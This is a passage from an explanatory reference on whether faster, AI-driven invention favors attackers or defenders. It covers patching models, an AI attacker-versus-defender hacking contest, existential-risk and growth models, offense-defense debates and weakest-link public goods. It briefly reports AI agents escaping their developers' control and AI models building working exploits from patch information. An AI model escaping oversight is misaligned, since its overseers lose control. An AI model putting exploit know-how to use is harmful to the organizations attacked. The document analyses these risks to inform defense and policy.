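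Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose every interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting its target. If an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship and the ship fires ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires a hundred, twenty get through. The ship would be safe if it could fill every possible path with interceptors, but that many would get in each other's way. More investment by both sides therefore keeps favoring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense against drone swarms might go better, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain. They leave pathogen attacks for later work.

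Saturation is not guaranteed in software either, because programmers keep writing more code. If new code raises the number of flaws from 10 to 15, an effort of 10 on each side leaves the attacker with 3.3 zero-days instead of none. Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of code defenders have to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders have a decisive long-run advantage only if they can find a large majority of the flaws faster than new ones appear. Schneier also discussed this prospect in a 2018 essay on AI and the balance between attack and defense.

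Their models also have a single round, in which both sides apply all their effort at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. Leaving out later rounds is a serious omission for a question about timing, because in a single round it makes no difference whether the defender finds a flaw a year before the attacker or a year after.

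### Why finding flaws is not enough

In the zero-day model, a flaw stops counting as soon as the defender finds it. In practice somebody has to write a patch, and administrators have to install it before an attacker strikes. The following extension, which is this reference's own, allows for that. Suppose defenders fix only a share p of the flaws they find in time. When both sides make an equal effort x, no greater than N, the attacker still finds x flaws. The chance that the defender has both found and fixed any one of them is px/N, so the attacker is left with:

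usable flaws = x × (N − px) / N

| Usable flaws when N = 10 | Effort 2 | Effort 5 | Effort 8 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders fix all they find in time (p = 1) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Defenders fix 80 percent (p = 0.8) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Defenders fix half (p = 0.5) | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Defenders fix 30 percent (p = 0.3) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |

The number of usable flaws peaks at an effort of N/(2p). Since nobody can find more than N flaws, more effort starts to favor defenders only if p is greater than one half. If defenders fix half of their discoveries or fewer, every increase in effort on both sides helps the attacker until both know every flaw in the program.

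Defenders who fix more than half of the flaws they find may still end up worse off than they are today. If each side now finds two in ten flaws and AI lets both find all of them, the attacker ends up with fewer usable flaws only if defenders fix more than 83 percent of what they find. In general, the share they fix must exceed 1/(1 + f), where f is the fraction of flaws each side finds today. Defenders therefore need to fix the largest share of flaws in the software that people have searched least.

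Compression can also reduce p, because if attackers learn to exploit flaws faster, a patch that would once have been in time comes too late. Suppose that better AI doubles both sides' effort from five to ten, but faster attacks cut p from 0.9 to 0.6. The number of usable flaws then rises from 2.75 to four, even though defenders now know about all ten.

The value of p differs between users of the same program. A company that installs updates automatically might have a p close to one, while a hospital with old machines might have a p well below one half. The same improvement in AI would then make the company safer and the hospital less safe. So fast invention could favor defenders at some organizations and attackers at others.

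The extension is still too favorable to defenders in one respect, because it leaves out what attackers learn from patches. A published patch shows where the flaw was, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built working attacks from little more than a flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the code that fixed it. They also report that, about a month into their search, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found.

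### A contest between AI attackers and defenders

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few direct comparisons of AI in attack and defense. It used a hacking game in which two teams receive identical computers with security flaws, and each team has to protect its own machine while breaking into the other's. Each team had two AI agents, one to attack and one to defend, all running Claude Sonnet 4. A match lasted 15 minutes. The defending agents had full administrator access to their own machine, while the attacking agents knew only the other machine's address.

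The experiment consisted of 23 matches, which gave 46 results for each role. Attacking agents got into the other machine in 13 cases, or 28 percent. Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 cases, or 54 percent, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But patching one flaw is an easy test to pass. The game also checked whether each machine kept providing its normal services, and defending agents often broke these by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. They patched a flaw and kept everything running in only 24 percent of cases. In 15 percent of cases, they did both and no intruder got in.

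Neither of the stricter results differs significantly from the attackers' 28 percent. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity and as a challenge to the claim that AI favors attackers. With so few matches, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-percentage-point lead for defenders who kept their services running to a 22-point lead for attackers. The percentages also depend heavily on what counts as success. Intruders failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but that count includes machines whose flaws the attacking agent never found or never managed to exploit. In a few cases the researchers couldn't tell whether a defense had worked or the attacking agent had made a mistake. A test of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would require knowing how close the defenders came to finding all the flaws, which nobody can say because the game's operator did not publish a list of each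 machine's flaws.

Other features of the experiment call for caution. People had to redirect some of the agents. The model is now several generations old, and the Firefox results suggest that the balance between finding and exploiting flaws has shifted since then. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that runs the agents, and the paper recommends that defenders adopt that software.

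The most important feature for the question of compression is that both sides worked under the same conditions. A defending agent could change its one machine immediately, without waiting for a supplier to write a patch, getting a manager's approval or repeating the repair on a thousand other computers. In the formula for the exposure window, L was a matter of minutes. These conditions made it easier to compare the difficulty of the two jobs, but they left out the delay that most worries people who expect attackers to win. They also removed the defenders' usual chance to prepare before an attack. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that real organizations patch much more slowly, and they suggest that future contests add realistic obstacles, such as patches that have to pass through several stages before they take effect.

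## The view that a shorter dangerous period lowers total risk

Some people favor faster invention even though they accept that it would make each year more dangerous. They argue that a faster transition leaves fewer years in which an existential catastrophe could happen before the world becomes safe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. It can happen only once, so the total chance of it over the whole period matters more than the chance in any particular year.

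Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year and the dangerous period lasts a century. The total risk is then 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18 percent. If faster progress shortens the period to ten years but triples the yearly risk, the total falls to about 6 percent. The yearly risk would have to rise about tenfold to make the ten years as dangerous as the century. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fast progress to raise the yearly risk, but the total would not necessarily rise.

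### State risks and step risks

Whether a shorter transition is safer depends on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks, which grow the longer a condition lasts, from step risks, which people face once for each transition they make. Nuclear war is a state risk for as long as rival countries keep large arsenals. Switching on a new kind of AI whose effects nobody can predict is a step risk.

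A state risk of 0.2 percent a year adds up to about 18 percent over 100 years but only 2 percent over ten. A shorter period doesn't reduce step risks this way. If a society has to take ten steps that each carry a 2 percent risk, the total is about 18 percent whether it takes them in a century or a decade. Haste may also make each step riskier, because it leaves less time for testing. If haste doubles the risk of each step to 4 percent, the total is about 34 percent.

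A real transition would probably involve both kinds of risk. With the state risk and the ten steps above, the slow century has a total risk of about 33 percent. The fast decade has a total risk of about 20 percent if the steps are no riskier than before, and about 35 percent if haste doubles their risk. The two speeds are equally dangerous if haste raises the risk of each step from 2 to 3.75 percent. Nobody has measured how much haste adds to the risk, so people with similar values can reasonably prefer different speeds.

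### How speed affects cumulative risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give this argument a mathematical form. They work with the hazard rate, which is the chance of an existential catastrophe per unit of time. In their simplest model, it depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk:

cumulative risk = ∫ [hazard rate at A ÷ speed of progress at A] dA

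chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

Speed is in the denominator because a society advancing twice as fast spends half as long at each level. Imagine a society that passes through three stages of technology, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent a year, and is then practically safe. If each stage lasts 50 years, the cumulative risk is 0.35 and the chance of catastrophe is about 30 percent. If each lasts 25 years, the chance falls to about 16 percent.

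The faster society is still more likely to suffer a catastrophe in the first 50 years, with a chance of about 14 percent against 5 percent for the slower one, because it reaches the dangerous middle stage sooner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the paper's first version, one participant noted that the graphs covered hundreds of years, while people who discuss AI usually look 20 to 100 years ahead, and that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first 100 years. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

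A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that speeding through the dangerous period might stop being worthwhile if the peak in risk is high enough. In this model, crossing the peak faster is always safer, so its height matters only if society could stop before reaching it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that stopping forever isn't safe, because even a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

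*Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that standing still is dangerous, but it weighs that danger against the risk of progress, which isn't always smaller. A society could also stop for a few decades to prepare, and the thousand-year calculation hardly applies to a pause that short.

The result holds only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero, and does so fast enough. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, with or without a temporary acceleration. The acceleration must also be "sector-neutral," meaning that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up equally.

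### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The simplest model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Thorstad had objected that people who believe in a temporary "time of perils" mostly assert it without a strong defense. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer with a second model, in which growing wealth makes people willing to pay for safety. It rests on four assumptions:

- New technology lets people consume more, and it also raises the hazard rate unless somebody acts.
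- A planner can lower the hazard rate by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a risky production method or paying for pandemic detection.
- An extra dollar of consumption is worth less to people the richer they are.
- The planner weighs these costs and benefits correctly, although the planner may care little about the distant future.

If x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, then:

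hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

In their main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles. If they keep consumption at its old level and spend all the gains on safety, x falls to 1/2 and the hazard rate halves, since 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

In a poor society the planner spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rate climbs with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve," after the idea that pollution follows the same path as countries develop. Civilization has a chance of lasting survival only if the value of an extra dollar falls by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent rise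 in consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it falls by 1.5 percent, a central estimate from macroeconomics.

Faster growth helps here because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and because the prospect of a richer future gives the planner more reason to protect it now.

In the simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The chance of survival is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the danger lasts for centuries. In the long run the hazard rate falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. These figures are not forecasts, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard rate from an often-cited figure by the economist Nicholas Stern and chose the date of the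 peak partly to make a clear graph.

They also warn against reading the paper as a case for leaving dangerous technology unregulated. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

### How haste can make steps riskier

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model step risks separately and call them "transition risk." In that model, the hazard rate depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without any safety policy, the cumulative risk of crossing a given stretch of technology is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as with the ten steps of 2 percent each. If ζ is 1.3, going ten times faster roughly doubles the cumulative risk, because 10^0.3 is about 2. If all the danger comes from taking steps, the safest choice is to stop taking them.

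Safety spending makes faster development look safer, because one measure can cover many experiments. A program that monitors wastewater for new pathogens costs about the same whether one laboratory is doing risky work or ten. Every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, however, so that cost rises with the number of laboratories. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula gives too much weight to shared measures, and they consider the effect of speed on transition risk ambiguous.

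The paper's claim about speed has become more qualified. In the first version, which he wrote alone in 2019, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth raises risk initially but improves humanity's chances in the long run. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say instead that the growth rate that minimizes risk is usually positive and "may easily be high." According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, this rate can be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

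The earlier example shows how an intermediate speed can be safest. With a state risk of 0.2 percent a year, ten steps of 2 percent each, and ζ equal to 1.3, total risk is about 33 percent at the ordinary pace. It falls to about 29 percent when progress is two and a half times faster, then rises above 34 percent at ten times. Someone could therefore accept that the world should speed up and still think a century of progress in a decade is too fast.

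### Protections that take years to install

In the second model, the hazard rate falls as soon as the planner gives up consumption. But a defense that takes ten years to install provides little protection in the meantime, however much people are willing to pay for it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a similar problem in a short example where safety improves on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology. The hazard rate is A × (1 + t)^(−2), where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk is finite and civilization may survive. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. They use the example to show that an acceleration can be fatal when safety does not keep pace, and then turn to the planner who adjusts immediately.

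A fixed installation time is a milder version of the same problem. Suppose ten dangerous inventions arrive over a century, one every ten years, and each adds 0.1 percent a year to the hazard rate until a protection is installed ten years later. The total risk is about 9.5 percent. If research goes ten times faster, the inventions arrive a year apart, but each still leaves people exposed for ten years, so the total risk is still about 9.5 percent. The danger behaves like a step risk, because each invention adds the same amount of risk however fast research goes. If a backlog like the one described earlier stretches installation to 15 years, the total rises to about 14 percent.

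Faster research can lower the total risk from a danger that already exists, even if installing the defense takes just as long. Suppose the danger adds 0.2 percent risk a year until somebody invents a defense in year 100 and installs it by year 110. The total risk is about 20 percent. If research is ten times faster, the invention comes in year 10 and the danger ends in year 20, so the total risk is about 4 percent.

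| Total risk | Ordinary pace | Research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Existing danger, ten-year installation | 20% | 4% |
| Ten new dangers, ten-year installation | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Ten new dangers, installation slows to 15 years when research speeds up | 9.5% | 14% |

In the earlier air-cleaning example, protection would have come first at the ordinary pace, so the total risk rises from almost nothing. Much of the case for speed therefore still holds despite deployment lags if most of the danger comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals, and if faster research would produce a remedy. The case is much weaker if most of the danger comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet.

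### Whether people would pay for safety in time

There is some evidence that people spend more on safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the share of spending on health has risen dramatically, and that the sharp rise in research on alternative energy may also be a shift toward safety. But a patient who buys medical care gets most of the benefit, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing for it.

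Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the result may weaken or reverse if policy is far from optimal, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that policy is far from optimal. Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending 400 billion dollars effectively over a decade would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this is about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world was spending about 100 million dollars a year specifically on existential risk in 2020. Total spending that reduces the risk is probably much higher, because Ord's figure leaves out regulation and programs with other main purposes. Still, if Shulman and Thornley are roughly right, a careful planner would already have bought the extra protection at that price.

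Rivalry is another reason to doubt that wealth brings safety. A comment in the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* discussion pointed out that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a lack of coordination could prevent spending on safety. It also considers AI systems that take on fixed values before anyone realizes growth is raising the risk, in which case protective measures might never come. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general answer is that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough to outweigh this potentially large benefit." That condition is fair, but a failure lasting ten or twenty years could meet it if a century of inventions arrives in that time.

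### How much a pause could teach

Slower progress may also give people time to learn how to make a technology safe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the two kinds of risk to AI. Slower research adds state risk because it means more months at each level of capability, but safety researchers use those months to build knowledge that lowers every later risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly describes a pause as stopping step risk, while state risk continues at the frozen level of capability and shrinks as knowledge grows.

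*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a year of safety research cuts all later hazard rates to about 36 percent of what they would have been. At that rate of learning, a one-year pause lowers total risk if the remaining cumulative risk exceeds about one year of state risk at the current level. If researchers learned a tenth as fast, the threshold would be about ten years of state risk. The faster rate matches one that *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* derives from a judgment about overall risk, so it is assumed rather than measured. The rate may change as AI improves, since more capable models can make safety research more or less productive. If researchers can learn most of what they need only by working with more advanced systems, a pause at today's level would teach them little.

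## The view that technology does not decide the balance

The three views so far treat technology as the main influence on how much danger people face. Other writers doubt this. Some think the balance between attackers and defenders soon returns to normal after a new invention. Some think skill, organization and strategy matter more than devices. Others think institutions adopt new technology too slowly for a century of change to happen in a decade.

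### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok (2023) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that past technological revolutions have barely changed the balance between offense and defense. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but hackers have neither taken over the internet nor been driven out of it. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with growth in the economy and in the share of it that is online. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks.

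Tabarrok also cited a graph showing that the rate of war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013 varied a lot from year to year but had almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. He suggested that this is because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a tool that makes attack easier both helps and threatens the people who use it. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs a lot of evidence.

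Critics replied that the graph has a logarithmic scale, which makes large changes look small. A line that looks fairly steady moves between roughly 1 and 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people. In a world of eight billion, that is the difference between 80,000 and 8 million deaths a year. The world wars killed tens of millions of people before the rate returned to normal, and that return does not help a society that an enemy has already destroyed. An exposure window of eight years would be a small bump on a line covering six centuries, but it could be long enough for a disaster from which nobody recovers.

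War deaths are also a poor measure of the balance. The First World War strongly favored defenders, yet its death rate was among the highest on the graph. The rate may depend mostly on how many people a country is willing to lose before it stops fighting, which could stay about the same while weapons change. The internet may have stayed calm for a similar reason, because people limit what they expose to attack. They moved their money and records online once strong encryption made this reasonably safe, and they would have kept more offline if attackers had been winning. Neither kind of restraint would limit the deaths from a pathogen released by someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

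A few enormous wars account for much of the killing, so even six centuries of data can't show whether the worst wars are getting deadlier. This weakens confident claims that their deadliness is stable as much as it weakens claims that it is rising.

Tabarrok is right that many frightening predictions about computers would have been wrong, but his case about cybersecurity looks weaker than it did in 2023. In *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues*, Krugman (2026) interviewed the technology analyst Azeem Azhar after an attack involving PHP, a programming language that Azhar said runs 70 percent of websites. Azhar thinks hacking has entered a "new regime" because AI can find many flaws quickly and combine them in ways people would not. It is too early to tell whether this is a lasting shift or one of the spikes that Tabarrok's argument allows for.

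### Skill, goals and management

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, thinks one can assess the balance between offense and defense only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. She rejects the assumption, often made in political debate over cyberattacks, that computer networks favor attackers. She compares the attacker's benefits minus costs with the defender's. Both depend on each side's goals and how well it manages complicated technology.

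She accepts that complex software helps attackers in principle, because defenders are unlikely to find every flaw first. But an organization can check its code for common errors, scan its own network and install updates promptly. She thinks attackers have succeeded mostly because their goals were simple and their victims were badly managed.

Her main example is Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The attackers had to get into the computers and also learn how Iranian engineers ran the centrifuges, knowledge that engineers often pass on without writing it down. Collecting it required human spies, which was expensive and risky. If AI had made only the hacking cheaper, the attackers would still have had to pay for the spying. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and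 that it delayed the nuclear program by less than three months. But both sides valued the outcome far more than the operation cost, so an unfavorable cost ratio would not necessarily have stopped the attack.

Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet was too unusual to tell us much about cheap attacks on thousands of victims. He thinks studies of one attacker against one defender miss the danger to the internet as a whole. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers compromised a software supplier with many customers. A researcher could count that as one campaign, break-ins at the 110 organizations the hackers actively exploited, or hidden access to 18,000 organizations. One of the most complete academic datasets contained 267 incidents over a decade, while a computer security database listed 5,258 confirmed breaches in a single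 year.

Slayton and Healey can both be right, because a well-run bank may defeat almost everyone who attacks it while attackers as a group still find plenty of other victims. Healey finds that most of the reasons people gave in 1991 for an attacker's advantage still applied 30 years later. This supports Tabarrok's claim that the balance is stable, but not his optimism, since a stable balance can still favor attackers.

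Scholars of war have had a similar dispute about older weapons. Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, modern artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons, and challenged the common belief that some inventions favor attack and others defense. Defenders of the theory, such as Sean Lynn-Jones, can answer that it requires only that technology as a whole makes attack cheaper or more expensive relative to defense, not that each weapon fits into one of two groups. Coletta, reviewing Lieber's book *War and the Engineers*, thought a more practical version of the theory might survive, but that it would have to explain when, if ever, people can engineer technology to preserve peace.

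Studying AI's effect doesn't require settling all of this dispute. Lohn takes no position on whether attackers are ahead now and asks only whether AI would help or hurt them.

### How a defense can invite an attack

Missile defense shows why strategy matters even for a device that can only stop attacks. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds 200 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting its target. If the rival launches everything, the interceptors stop about 160 warheads and 840 get through, which is hardly better than having no defense.

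If the country with interceptors strikes first and destroys 95 percent of its rival's warheads on the ground, the rival has only 50 left for retaliation, and the attacker can fire four interceptors at each. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, all four miss a given warhead only 0.16 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about 8 percent. Interceptors that are almost useless against a full attack are therefore very valuable to a country that attacks first.

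The rival can make the same calculation. In a crisis, it may launch before it loses its warheads, which gives the country with interceptors another reason to strike first. In calmer times, it may build more warheads. Either can happen even if neither government wants a war. Partly to avoid these dangers, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that limited missile defenses.

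Two rivals also have two balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose country A needs two dollars of attacking forces to offset each dollar that country B spends on defense, while B needs only 25 cents to offset each dollar of A's defense. A is a poor attacker but an even worse defender, because it must spend four dollars to offset each dollar of B's attacking forces. B is good at both but better at attack, because it needs 50 cents to offset each dollar of A's attacking forces. Both countries therefore get more for their money by preparing to attack. This is true whenever the product of the two attack ratios is below one, and here it is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. If A makes its defense twice as cost-effective, B needs 50 cents instead of 25 to attack, and the product rises to one. Both sides do better by investing in defense only if A improves by more than that.

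Protection against disease could have a similar effect. A state might hesitate to release a contagious pathogen because it could spread to its own people. If it can vaccinate them quickly and its enemy can't vaccinate anyone, it has less to fear. Compression could make this worse if one country gets protection years before another and sees the interval as an opportunity to attack.

This problem arises mainly between rivals that can threaten each other. A hospital that patches its computers doesn't give criminals a new reason to fear it, and a city that cleans its indoor air doesn't threaten a terrorist group with attack. Missile defense is a good reason to ask who will get a protective technology and when, but not to oppose protection in general.

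### Whether slow adoption restrains attackers

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. In their account, researchers invent AI methods, developers turn them into useful products, and people and organizations then decide whether to adopt those products. Fast progress in AI methods doesn't remove the delays in product development and adoption.

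Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is a poor guide to how much people use AI in 2026, but it shows how large the gap between access and heavy use can be.

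Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on new science, because much of it requires experiments on people or organizations, and societies will not let AI developers run as many of these as they like. MacAskill and Moorhouse, by contrast, think better experiments and simulations can avoid much of the delay.

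If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, invention may speed up much less than tenfold. But slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because it also keeps the deployment lag long. In the air-cleaning example, speeding up research only about 1.4 times was enough to eliminate the defenders' lead.

Slow adoption protects people only to the extent that it also delays attackers. It probably delays an army, which has to buy equipment, retrain soldiers and change its plans, but a lone hacker has no workforce to retrain or regulator to satisfy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organizational adoption. They say their argument about misuse depends instead on the offense-defense balance and on how well society prepares.

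Some attackers with few resources appear to have adopted AI already. *Will AI Break the Internet?* (2026), an opinion piece that calls for a freeze on frontier AI development, reports that apparent amateurs used AI to break into more than 100 companies, paying as little as $50 per successful break-in. In the earlier ransom example, small firms became worth attacking at ten times that cost. The average cost could be higher than $50, but the report is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers will take decades to adopt AI.

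Biological attackers still face practical delays, such as the time it takes to get materials and learn techniques. These delays come from physical work, so evidence about how slowly offices adopt AI is of little use in predicting how long the delays will last.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and keep functioning. They would put most defenses at the places where attackers do harm, rather than inside AI models. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the model's user is a marketer or a criminal, but an email filter can scan for signs of fraud. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not the buyer had help from AI.

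They oppose most efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the methods for building it are widely known and it requires no scarce material, like enriched uranium, that could be controlled. If society relies mainly on restricting access, a leaked model or a cheaper training method could expose everyone at once. They accept that some measures they favor, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. But early warning systems and better defenses for hospitals would be useful under almost any forecast.

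However, resilience also depends on slow institutions. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that it needs money and cooperation from many more people than restrictions on AI companies do, and that the US government has done little so far. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They also note that attackers briefly overwhelmed defenders in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Their own theory of adoption gives little reason to expect badly funded organizations to prepare quickly.

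*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to the historical comparison because effects that start gradually need not stay gradual. Narayanan has kept the comparison, and in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he still expected the major effects to take decades. But in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), written after AI agents escaped their developers' control, he and Kapoor say new evidence has changed their views on safety. They remain cautiously optimistic, though, that investment can let methods of control keep pace.

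### Making the claim specific

These doubts make it hard to defend a statement as broad as "AI favors attackers," but they are a much weaker objection to a claim about a particular threat, target and attacker. Slayton's work suggests that such specific claims can differ widely, since stealing files from a badly run office takes far less knowledge than secretly damaging a centrifuge.

The formula for the exposure window also accounts for skill and organization. In the earlier patching example, faster attacks exposed a business that installed updates within two weeks, but a business that installed them within a day would have stayed safe. Good management protects the quicker business, but the slower one is in danger because the technology changed.

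## Does one unprotected target undo the rest?

A business that installs every update within a day can still lose its records or electricity because a supplier took months to install its own updates. Whether the supplier's delay cancels the business's effort depends on how separate efforts combine to protect everyone. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, and their answers help identify which defenses can keep up with faster invention.

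### Three ways that efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each landowner builds a dike along one stretch of the coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dike, it floods the whole island, so that dike determines how well everyone is protected. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the contributor who does least. The level of a best-shot good depends on the single most successful contributor. The level of an additive good, the kind economists usually study, depends on the sum of all contributions.

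Suppose three people put in 2, 5 and 8 units of effort:

- Additive: 2 + 5 + 8 = 15
- Weakest link: min(2, 5, 8) = 2
- Best shot: max(2, 5, 8) = 8

If the third person does one unit more, the sum and the maximum rise but the minimum stays at 2, because only the first person can raise it.

Many real cases fall between these extremes. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count, and "better-shot" goods, where the largest matters most. Its examples include dike building.

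### Who does the work

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian asked who would do the work if everyone chose their own level of effort. With an additive or best-shot good, the participant who gains most per dollar of effort does all the work, and the others free-ride, enjoying the protection without contributing. Nobody can free-ride on a weakest-link good, because anyone who stops working loses protection too, but nobody gains by doing more than the least willing participant.

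Suppose ten firms value a reliable network equally, but a unit of security effort costs nine of them $1 and the tenth $5. In Varian's model, firms that decide separately end up no better protected than if all ten had to pay $5. If they decided together, they would choose the level of effort justified by the average cost of $1.40, so the nine could gain by paying part of the tenth firm's bill. Larger groups tend to be less reliable in this model because they are more likely to include a firm with very high costs.

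Varian also shows that the two kinds of good require different liability rules. With an additive good, a court can hold liable whoever could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost. With a weakest-link good, it works better to set a standard of care, such as installing security updates within two weeks, and hold liable only those who don't meet it.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found in experiments that people free-rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, as predicted. This is encouraging for defenders, but a weakest-link good also requires people to trust each other. In a textbook game reproduced in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, two players each receive 2 if both contribute 1. A player who contributes alone loses 1, so contributing makes sense only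 if the other player is more than 50 percent likely to contribute.

Trust is much harder with 50 players and the same payoffs. If each of the other 49 is 98 percent likely to pay, all of them pay only 37 percent of the time. The expected benefit is then 0.74, which is less than the cost, so a sensible player doesn't pay. Paying makes sense only if each of the others is at least about 98.6 percent likely to pay. Secrecy can make things worse. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, by Barbieri and Malueg, shows that when participants don't know each other's costs, even the best outcome they can reach voluntarily is inefficient.

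### Inventing a defense and deploying it

Inventing a defense is mostly a best-shot task. If a hundred teams look for a vaccine and one finds it, factories can copy that team's design, and the other 99 teams' results hardly matter. AI speeds up this work directly because it can supply more teams and improve the best ones.

How much one unprotected target matters depends on the defense. A mask helps its wearer whatever other people do, and vaccination can stop an epidemic once enough people are immune. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is close to a weakest-link problem, because if 49 of 50 suppliers check their customers, an attacker can order from the fiftieth. Protecting connected computers is similar if breaking into one gives access to all of them.

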